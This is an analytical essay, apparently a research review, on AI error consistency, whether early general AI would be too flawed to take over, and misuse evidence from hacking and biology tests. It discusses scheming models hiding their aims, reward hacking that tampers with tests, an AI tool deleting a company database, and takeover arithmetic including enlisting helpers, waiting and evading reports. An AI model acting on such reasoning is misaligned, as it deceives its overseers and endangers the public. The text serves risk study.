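The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) sharply criticizes the paper, mainly for its use of the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a plan, but a superintelligent system could have high error incoherence and still hardly ever fail. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and asks why anyone should find its "incoherence" reassuring.

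Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goals the model pursued would differ between copies and over time. But he accepted that the paper's blog post was sloppy and apologised for it. Another team member wrote under RobertM's post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

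RobertM also argues that the experiment counts lack of ability as bias. A small model that can't find the bottom of the bowl may repeatedly stop in the wrong place, and the measure treats it like a model aiming for a different point. Bias could then fall in larger models because they are more able, even if their aims haven't changed. Sohl-Dickstein was not sure what distinction RobertM had in mind. He said that he trusts measured trends across model sizes more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems, since such trends have often held from toy models up to intelligent ones. That is a good reason to measure trends, but when a measure combines wrong aims with inability, its trend can't show which of the two is shrinking.

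On the effect of size, Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that two of the three settings, the 2023 opinion survey and the small optimizers, show a clear link between greater intelligence and more incoherent errors. The third setting, the only one that measures language models, has mixed results.

RobertM also says the paper assumes away models that deceive. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive schemer, a model that hides its real aim, fits the framework well, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted and so show up as bias. That is true once the model acts on its aim. But while it was still hiding the aim, it would answer science questions as well as it could, since none of the tests gave it much to gain by failing, and its errors would look like an honest model's.

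The finding on reasoning length holds up best against these objections, but its cause is uncertain. If questions had only two possible answers, the longer and shorter halves could not have the same accuracy but different error incoherence under the Brier score. GPQA has four options, so they can. A model that is right 40% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.4 if all its wrong answers are the same and 0.6 if they are spread evenly over the other three options. Perhaps long reasoning scatters the model's answers, or perhaps the scatter comes from the questions, because some have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible. Users could treat unusually long reasoning as a warning either way, but they could learn less from it about the model itself.

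One commenter defended the paper by arguing that if AI becomes very good at achieving goals before training has given it the right ones, its failures should be consistent, because it should pick the best action for its wrong goal each time. Inconsistent failures in a powerful model would therefore be evidence against that scenario. The commenter thought this evidence extremely weak for now, which seems about right, since multiple-choice science questions give a model little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal.

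Hägele and colleagues have revised both the paper's abstract and the blog post. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the programme of ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, replaces "incoherence" with "error incoherence". It still predicts that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and it has a new point on the limits of the method. It no longer says that the results shift alignment priorities, although it still advises worrying relatively more about flawed training goals.

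### Later evidence on repeated mistakes

The main models in the experiment came out in the first half of 2025, before any of the top models on Humanity's First Exam. Later studies have examined the question with other methods, and their results don't all agree.

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had models answer each question 20 times and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers were concentrated on one option far more than chance would predict, and on many questions all the wrong answers were identical. This concentration was stronger in larger models and in those built for reasoning. Choosing questions where the most common answer was wrong favors consistent mistakes, but that alone doesn't explain why larger models repeat the same wrong answer more often.

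This is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues. A model might give the right answer 8 times in 20 and the same wrong answer the other 12. Its errors are as concentrated as they can be, but its error incoherence on the Brier measure is still 0.4 because its responses are split between two answers. Taking a majority vote over more samples makes such a model less accurate. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, while a majority vote among 101 attempts is right only about 2% of the time. Shen and Yao found that adding different models helped, since they are less likely to share the mistake.

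Support for the hot mess view comes mainly from research on agents. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) covers repeated runs by 11 families of leading models and attributes some of their failures to gradual drift. Successful runs of a task tend to use tools in a similar way, but a model that can do the task may still depart from that pattern by chance. On some tasks, however, models failed every time, consistently taking the wrong path.

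Systematic error is more prominent in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), where models predict how people in a particular group would judge something. Differences in error between models came mainly from bias. Training after the initial training on text cut variance about tenfold and generally increased bias. Developers who train a model to answer consistently may therefore cause it to repeat the same errors on questions of this kind.

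Repeating the original experiment on current models would not be hard, because DeepMind already has repeated answers from 18 models to every question in its exam. In the families where GPT-6.2 Astra makes any errors, about 29% of its answers are wrong, and the individual answers would show how those errors are spread across the four questions. A second attempt at a failed question would succeed about 71% of the time if the errors are spread evenly, but would usually fail if the model nearly always fails one question and seldom the others.

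### Accidents and wrong goals

Even a perfect measurement of error incoherence would not separate accidents from deliberate harm, because it compares only the outcomes of different runs, not the model's behavior within each run. Suppose an agent does its job in 97 runs out of 100, and in the other three it adopts a harmful aim and pursues it competently for a week. If each run is scored as right or wrong, the agent's error incoherence is 0.97, which means almost all of its error is variance, even though the harm in the three failed runs was deliberate.

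Language models could plausibly fail in this way. They write one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes how chance determines the next token when several are possible, and how the model then carries any mistake forward. A random slip early in a run can thus become a fixed error for the rest of it. Sohl-Dickstein's claim that wrong goals would differ between copies draws on what the experiment measured. His further claim that they would also change over time needs evidence from inside single runs.

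*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a little such evidence. It covers agents that had to keep waiting before they ate something. Among those that gave in, the ones whose explanations contained more reasoning words contradicted themselves more often. But the contradiction rate was only 0.43% in the quarter with the fewest such words and 1.54% in the next quarter, so most agents in those two quarters gave in without any obvious contradiction.

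Differences between copies would still make some harms less likely, because copies that each go wrong in their own way can't easily work towards a shared aim, whereas copies with the same wrong goal could. But a single copy can still do serious damage. The incidents that Hägele and colleagues cite include one in 2025 in which an AI coding tool wiped out a software company's database.

The experiment also left out training on a flawed measure of success, the most familiar way to give every copy of a model the same wrong goal. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them, which researchers call reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believed the target matched what people wanted. Where it doesn't, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model will hit the wrong target more reliably. They therefore recommend more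 work on reward hacking, which is sensible, but the recommendation rests on this reasoning rather than on their measurements.

Repetition is still a useful test for a failure that has already happened. An engineer can run copies of the agent in a simulation, starting just before the failure, and count how many do the same thing again. If most do, the cause probably lies in the model's training or instructions, and running more copies as a check will not help. If only a few do, an independent check before each irreversible step could prevent most of the damage, even if nobody finds out why those few went wrong.

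## The argument that early general AI would be too flawed to take over

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as broadly able as a person. In *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational physicist argued that the first such systems would be too flawed to take over the world, and that those that tried would fail and alert people to the danger. If that is right, unevenness and unreliability give people some protection, because a system with a harmful aim may be unable to achieve it.

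### From ordinary bugs to failed takeovers

The argument starts from the observation that all complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws. General AI will resemble both, so we should expect it to have flaws unless someone gives a strong reason to think otherwise.

Developers find and remove the flaws that make a system worse at its job, but they have little reason to look for others, so which flaws survive depends on what the system is for. The physicist gives the example of Bobby Fischer, the world chess champion who believed wild conspiracy theories. His beliefs did not affect his chess, so playing chess could not correct them. Bhatia's tile-sliding model had the same kind of flaw on a small scale.

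A takeover would require many skills, and no developer trains a system to combine them for that purpose. It would also involve steps that even a brilliant system couldn't work out by thought alone, because the calculation is too large for any computer or because the system lacks some of the facts. Scientists deal with such problems by experimenting, but experiments take time and often fail, and people may notice them.

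The system could look for its own flaws, but only with the same flawed mind. The physicist imagines an AI that is almost certain the earth is flat. Suppose it starts with odds of a billion to one, then sees evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the earth is round. It should still favour a flat earth by a million to one, and may find it easier to believe that somebody faked the evidence.

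The physicist concludes that general AI will perform worst at tasks far from its intended work, and that conquering the planet is about as far from that work as a task can be.

### A threshold for trying and a threshold for succeeding

In replies to readers, the physicist describes two thresholds. An AI system above the first is capable enough, and makes few enough errors, to escape its developers' control and attempt a takeover. A system above the second would succeed. The physicist thinks the second threshold is much higher, and that many systems will therefore pass only the first. Some of these will be unfinished, barely tested versions, which may be the first to attempt a takeover.

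The number of failed takeover attempts people would see depends on the gap between the thresholds, how fast AI improves, and how many of the systems in between would try. If AI takes three years to cross the gap and a new generation of models appears every six months, about six generations will fall within it. If AI crosses it in four months, there may be only one generation or none.

Thresholds on a single scale are a slightly odd fit for an argument about uneven AI. One reader offered a version that fits unevenness better. The early stages of a plan might mostly use skills close to what the system practised in training, such as writing text that influences people, while the later stages use skills much further from it. Training could then keep improving the early-stage skills while the later-stage skills lagged behind. The first threshold would depend on the skills needed to begin the plan,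 and the second on the system's weakest skill among those needed to finish it.

### Would developers fix the flaws first?

One reader objected that the first version's flaws don't matter, because developers will keep working on it. By the time the AI is useful, they will have removed enough bugs to make it a threat. The physicist replied that they will have removed only the bugs that affect its use, and that nobody will check the geopolitical judgment of an AI designed to make paperclips.

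This reply works for an AI that makes paperclips, but less well for what AI companies are trying to sell. Another reader listed skills that customers would pay for, including strategic planning, engineering, cybersecurity, persuading people and running large organisations. The skills needed to run a multinational company overlap with those needed to take control of the world far more than skill at chess overlaps with good judgement about conspiracy theories. The objection has become stronger since 2022, because companies now train their models to carry out long projects as agents.

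A third reader defended the physicist by pointing out that people also learn all these skills, but nobody is among the world's best at all of them. An AI trying to take over would have to compete with specialists, including other AI systems. The physicist also expected specialised AI to stay ahead of general AI, much as a champion swimmer, cyclist and runner competing as a relay team would easily beat the best triathlete.

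Events have gone against this prediction. Claude, the model that found the Riemann proof, is a general-purpose model, and general models have improved at most things from one generation to the next, though by very different amounts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, handles unfamiliar games well but still gets most counting questions wrong. Developers can evidently fix many flaws, but not all, without looking for them.

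### Knowing a weakness and waiting

A capable system might know what it is bad at, because training across many fields would reward it for an accurate picture of the world, including itself. The physicist had said that no AI could do a backflip on its first attempt after only reading manuals. A reader answered that the AI would know this, so it would choose a plan without backflips or get people to teach it first.

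The physicist doubts that any plan for a takeover could avoid such steps. It would involve many unpredictable people, and no training data exists for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so at some point the system would have to gamble. Waiting is also risky, since developers may soon build a more capable AI with different aims, and a system that expects this might try early despite poor odds. The reader thought a patient system could still succeed given enough time, so they disagree partly about how much time the system would expect to have.

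This kind of self-knowledge may be hard to acquire. A user could easily miss the intermittent failures in Humanity's First Exam after a few trials, and the model could miss them just as easily.

A system that overestimates itself will probably try to take over too soon and fail, but one that knows exactly how weak it is can wait. The physicist's argument therefore has to show that AI will have flaws it doesn't know about, not just that it will have flaws.

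### Getting help with a weak step

A system that knows its weakness could also get a person, a tool or another AI to do that part. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. The system has a 99% chance of success at nine of them and a 10% chance at the other. Its overall chance is

0.99⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

If it can hand the weak step to someone who succeeds 90% of the time, its chance becomes

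0.99⁹ × 0.90 ≈ 0.82

The helper doesn't need to be as good as the system is at everything else. Merely competent help raises the chance of success ninefold.

A system that is moderately unreliable at everything gains much less from help. With an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps, it completes all ten about 11% of the time, nearly the same as the uneven system without help. Handing one step to the same helper raises this only to 12%, because the other nine steps are still unreliable. Moderate unreliability across many steps therefore gives more protection than one severe weakness.

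Either system might do better by trying repeatedly, provided its errors vary between attempts. A system with a 10% chance of completing a step has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. But a failed step in a takeover, unlike a failed proof, could alert everyone.

Helpers may refuse to help, or may report what they have seen. If half of them did, the 82% would fall to 41%. Copies of the same model would be more likely to cooperate, but they share its weaknesses. A different model might have the missing skill, but it might also have different aims, and the physicist expects AI systems with conflicting aims to be rivals.

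The same reasoning applies to weaknesses that developers leave in on purpose. The physicist suggested keeping AI systems ignorant of a few dangerous subjects that they don't need for their work. An image generator, for example, doesn't need detailed quantum mechanics. This could reduce the danger without making the systems much less useful, but only to the extent that they can't get the missing knowledge from somebody else.

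### How quickly AI passes through the human range

Another objection is that AI often goes from mediocre to superhuman within months, which would leave little time for failed attempts. The usual example is the board game Go, where programs went from beating some good players to beating the best in the world in roughly a year.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a very different figure, more than 30 years, because it starts counting when programs reached the level of human beginners. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* describes how chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts (2020) also found that AI took over 30 years to cross the human range in draughts and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level in the video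 game StarCraft. AI progressed faster at classifying images, going from the level of untrained people to that of trained ones in three years.

Both sides are right about Go, since programs spent most of those years at amateur level and then passed the professionals quickly. The later stretch probably matters more for the two thresholds, because a system with a beginner's skills could hardly attempt a takeover. The decades that programs spent at that level are therefore weak evidence about how long the dangerous period would last.

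Evidence from language models suggests that going from average to top human performance takes AI years. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* put people and models on a common scale, using their scores on technical and scientific tests. The best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled people from other fields in early 2024, and experts in the field in 2025. The lab predicted that they would match the best human performers around October 2027. The Riemann proof suggests that this date was too late, at least for mathematics.

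The scale only works because the lab left out eight of its 38 tests, mostly ones of common sense. When the lab put them back, average people ranked above the experts, because the average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which AI did poorly, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. Most groups also had only two to four scores. So three years from average to expert is a rough estimate for technical skills, and nobody has a comparable figure for other skills.

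In a 2025 online debate about how AI might cause a catastrophe, one participant estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely if people first had three years to study roughly human-level AI and use it for safety work. Other participants doubted that people would use the time well.

The physicist accepts that AI can improve within months at tasks it can practise at machine speed, such as Go. But self-driving cars took far longer than expected because they have to cope with rare events on real roads, and the physicist thinks most of the work in a takeover would be more like driving. That would keep the two thresholds apart as long as a takeover requires the skills that AI learns slowly. If one quickly learned skill is enough, the thresholds may be very close together.

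### Many abilities together, or any one of several

Most of the disagreement is about whether a takeover requires many abilities together or just one of several. If it requires many, a system with a serious gap in any of them will fail, but if one is enough, the system's strongest ability matters most and its gaps hardly matter.

An uneven AI system that scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4 out of ten on five relevant abilities has the same average as an even one that scores 8 on all five. If a takeover requires at least 7 in every ability, only the even system can do it, but if it requires only a 9 in any one ability, only the uneven system can.

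The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz leans towards the first view. He puts the chance of catastrophe at between 60 and 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2025 he wrote that more uneven abilities would lower his estimate and less uneven ones would raise it. But he thinks the risk goes up if AI is especially good at coding and AI research compared with its other abilities. A system like that might be able to remove its other weaknesses.

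One reader replied that greater jaggedness probably makes the danger come sooner, because a single superhuman ability, such as persuasion or hacking, could be enough. Another thought neither view was justified, since nobody knows which abilities a takeover requires or even how to categorise them sensibly. If people wrongly believe that it requires many, they will trust low scores on some of them too much. AI could also be bad at something essential that nobody has thought to measure, in which case people would be safer than they realised.

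The second reader seems right that the question is open. It is also unclear what should stay fixed when we compare a more jagged system with a less jagged one. A system becomes more jagged if it gets worse at its weakest tasks, which can only make a takeover harder for it, or if it gets better at its strongest tasks, which can only make one easier. The claim that jaggedness lowers risk is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these changes is involved. In the past few years, AI systems have improved enormously at their strongest tasks.

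Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats everyone despite obvious weaknesses. Its rating of about 3700 is over 800 points above the highest that any person has reached. Yet it misjudges some positions in which one side has many more pieces but can't break through the other's defences. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw, while Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for the side with more pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* discusses this example and concludes that an AI better than people at everything except one well-known set of visual puzzles could probably take over the world.

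This shows that a system can dominate without being equally good at everything, but chess is an easier case than a takeover. Positions that fool Stockfish are rare, and it can win without ever entering one. Its developers also test changes by having it play a great many complete games. A takeover has no equivalent of those practice games, and the system may be unable to avoid the step it is weak at. Stockfish also fits the physicist's view well, since it is superb at exactly what its developers test.

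The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. In the discussion of *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Knight Lee argues that there is no strong reason to expect AI to surpass people in engineering and wisdom at the same time, unless all its abilities jump at once. If engineering comes first, a system could become able to build dangerous things well before it could plan what to do with them. For a while, that would make a successful takeover less likely, but it would not reduce the chance of a disaster.

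### Other ways in which ability adds risk

The buggy mess argument is about whether an AI could succeed if it tried. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research treats this as only one of three reasons why risk grows with ability. Redwood also expects more capable models to be more likely to deceive their developers, especially if they do more of their reasoning internally and less in text that people can read. And it expects companies to use such models much more, with wider permissions and less checking, because they will be so productive.

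A company decides how much freedom to give a model mostly by how useful it is, which depends on its strengths. A model that programs very well but has poor judgment could therefore get wide access to a company's computers. Its weaknesses would hinder it most during the takeover itself. Redwood Research thinks that even an AI that had escaped all control would need to be very capable to take over, because it would still have to outcompete humanity.

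Redwood gives rough estimates of the risk if a company takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. AI that triples the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure is 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold and 25% for AI that can only just fully automate it. Redwood calls these estimates very uncertain. They rise with the AI's ability to speed up AI research, which also worries Mowshowitz, so a system could reach the highest of these risk levels while remaining bad at many other things.

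Redwood also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high. This is similar to the physicist's idea that early systems would try to take over and fail. Redwood is less confident in its expectation if models continue to reason in readable text. In that case, it thinks serious misalignment might become plausible only once models are already very powerful.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect more accidents and misuse from a system that is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks common sense, because it might pursue the goal someone gave it without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. They also predict that such a system would be less able to carry out complicated plans across several fields by itself. It would therefore continue to depend on people, and the risk of losing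 control of it would be lower than with a system whose abilities are even.

The two predictions can both be true because they concern different harms. A very uneven system might wreck a laboratory by accident and still be unable to take over a country. The second prediction depends partly on people supervising such systems more closely, which Morris and colleagues think is likely. The prediction could fail if a model's successes lead people to trust it with work it is bad at, a danger they also mention. They suggest watching for improvement in a model's weakest abilities, because complex catastrophes seldom depend on a single skill. This is sensible if a catastrophe requires many abilities, but it would give no warning of one that requires only a single strong ability.

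### Would early failures serve as warnings?

In a later essay, the physicist describes how failed takeover attempts by AI could make people safer. After each one, people would monitor AI more closely and improve their security, so the next attempt would be harder. They would also put more money into safety research and have better data for it, so the next systems would be less likely to try.

The physicist illustrates this with invented numbers. At first, one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion could take over, so almost every AI is hostile but unable to take over. Some of them rebel, and the public reaction forces developers to improve. The share of friendly systems rises to one in a thousand and then to half, while the share able to take over stays at one in a billion because better defences offset the AIs' growing abilities.

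The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. One critic objected that if an AI fails to end the world, people will build a more capable one. The physicist answered that earlier failures change the world in which the later AI has to operate. That is fair, but defences would have to keep pace with AI for as long as it improves. The numbers also depend on each AI's strengths and faults being independent of the others'. Millions of copies may come from a few dozen models, and copies of a model share most of its strengths and faults, so there could be far fewer independent failures to learn from than in the example.

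A failure also has to be recognisable to serve as a warning. A clumsy attempt at gaining power may look like an ordinary malfunction, and developers might fix the immediate fault and carry on. Critics point out that models already tamper with programming tests, yet developers keep building more capable ones. An obviously deliberate attempt would get a much stronger reaction, but it might do terrible harm. The physicist's own example of a warning is a rogue AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it.

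The lessons also may not carry over to more capable systems. In the 2025 debate, one participant imagined two dozen differences between AI that can't take over and AI that can. Even if half of them showed up early and careful people foresaw another quarter, the remaining six would come as a surprise, and one might be fatal. Another participant replied that a difference isn't necessarily a problem, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that pessimists need to explain which differences would defeat which safety measures.

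Both accepted that one difference is especially worrying. A system may behave well only because it knows it can't win, in which case its good behaviour doesn't show what it will do once it can. Developers could then learn more from the failures of earlier, less careful systems than from its own record.

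## Hacking, biology and the danger of a single strong ability

An AI system that tries to take over the world may fail because it lacks some essential skill. A criminal who uses the same system may already have that skill, or may not need it. The danger from misuse therefore depends more on a system's strongest abilities than on its weakest, though how much more varies between fields. Researchers have tested AI in two of the most worrying fields, hacking and biology, with very different results.

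### The hacking test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks by themselves. In earlier tests, it planted a weak route for them to find. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then attacked it without human help. The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

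| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra got most of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* wrong. But in AISI's simulations, both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its simulations before.

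GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. However, an attacker doesn't need perfect reliability, because a failed run costs only a few hundred dollars unless somebody notices it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection or cause real damage. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold. The next version will test this starting point and the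 intended one separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

AISI regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do. Even with the setup error, the change since spring is striking. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That simulation was a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months later.

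Models' hacking abilities have improved faster than the institute forecast. It tracks the length of hacking tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models appeared to exceed even that pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

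Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another outside test that found more gaps. The model attacked real software and hardware, and succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none in the top category, Elite. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones may be chance, or the people who rated the challenges' difficulty may have misjudged what is hard for AI.

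### The biology trial

The best experiment on biology tested people using AI rather than AI alone. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

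The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

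The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had planned because both groups did so badly. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In cell growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

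The same kind of help appears to make a much bigger difference in computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half.

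Laboratory work involves manual skills that are hard to convey in text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made mistakes that novices could not spot, often giving wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials. As a result, people with AI were no more likely to order the right things, although they submitted their first orders sooner. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

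The models tested are now well over a year old. Most, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, came out before the trial began, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The developers' safety filters for dangerous biology were off, so refusals don't explain the models' poor help. Newer models may well give better sequences, which would remove one obstacle, but novices would still have to learn the hands-on lab work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder than the one they tested.

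### Why the user makes up for a system's weaknesses

An AI system acting alone has to find help with whatever it does badly, and its helpers may refuse or report it. A person misusing AI already wants the plan to succeed, and can do the steps the AI is bad at, use a different model for some of them, and discard attempts that fail.

But the user has to be able to do what the AI can't. In the earlier example of a ten-step takeover plan, a competent helper raised the chance of success from about 9% to 82% by doing the one step the AI was bad at. If the user is no better at that step than the AI, the chance stays at about 9%, and making the AI perfect at the other nine steps would raise it only to 10%.

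In hacking, the user may have little left to do, since the Astra models needed only a general goal and every step took place on a computer. In the biology trial, the AI couldn't do the physical lab work, and neither could most novices. A trained biologist could do it, and would also be better at spotting a wrong DNA sequence. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much AI would help someone with laboratory experience.

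The arithmetic also depends on the user knowing which steps to leave to the AI. Novices often don't know this, and an uneven system may offer some protection against misuse because its good answers make novices more likely to believe its bad ones. But this protection fades as users who can safely test their results learn which answers to trust.

Attackers are already combining their own skills with AI of moderate ability. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers mostly use ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, or buy illegal access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. AI can enable this kind of misuse just by making attacks faster and cheaper, even if it can't do anything a skilled person couldn't.

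Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the hacking safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. But an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one. In practice attempts won't be independent, so the actual chance may differ.

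Refusals also don't protect against open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In 2025 these trailed the best closed models at hacking by six to ten months. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in closed models' abilities as quickly. Safeguards on closed models therefore mainly give defenders time to prepare.

### The PHP emergency

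Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). *Cybersecurity awareness will continue until it improves* (todb, 2026) includes the episode, known as PHP2Shell, in that month's wave of "black swan" events.

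Word of the flaws leaked early. Anyone with similar models might now find them too, and many people feared that attackers would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

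So the defenders probably came out ahead, but only because people who ran websites acted quickly. AI had made it faster to find the flaws, but the fixes still had to reach many separate sites. The same is happening with other software, where each fix protects only those who install it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the head of the NCSC, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

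Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One plausible reason is that AI is unreliable. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defender's AI could shut down the systems it was meant to protect. Lower reliability may therefore make AI safer in one respect, by hindering a system that acts alone, while giving human attackers an advantage over human defenders.

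### Thresholds for named abilities

AI developers try to catch dangerous abilities with capability thresholds. A developer names an ability, describes a level of it that would require extra safeguards, and tests each new model against that description. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

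OpenAI prepares safeguards before it has proof that a model has reached the Critical level. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out that level, so it began preparing safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed in September that Astra was the company's first Critical model, and both GPT-6.2 models received the same rating in November. Meeting either condition is enough for the rating. AISI's test supports it under the second condition, while the evidence for the first is more mixed because Astra failed all of Irregular's Elite challenges.

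Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Treating Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold doesn't contradict the biology trial, which tested older models and only novices. Companies may reasonably add safeguards before anyone has shown that a model does harm.

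An average score can't replace these thresholds. Suppose testers measured a model on all 232 work activities in the US Department of Labor's list, and hacking was one of them. If the model went from average human ability to three standard deviations above it at hacking, and nothing else changed, its average would rise by 3/232, or about 0.013 standard deviations, which is too little for anyone to notice. The jaggedness index would reflect the change a little better, rising from zero to about 0.2 if the model had been average at everything, but it wouldn't show which ability had improved.

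Thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought to name, and they can give very little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never got through Zero Energy, although AISI thinks it might have with more time or different instructions. The next major model, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. When results jump from no successes to all successes between one model and the next, the test can confirm that the newer model is dangerous but can't help anyone prepare for it.

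### Would a rising floor give warning?

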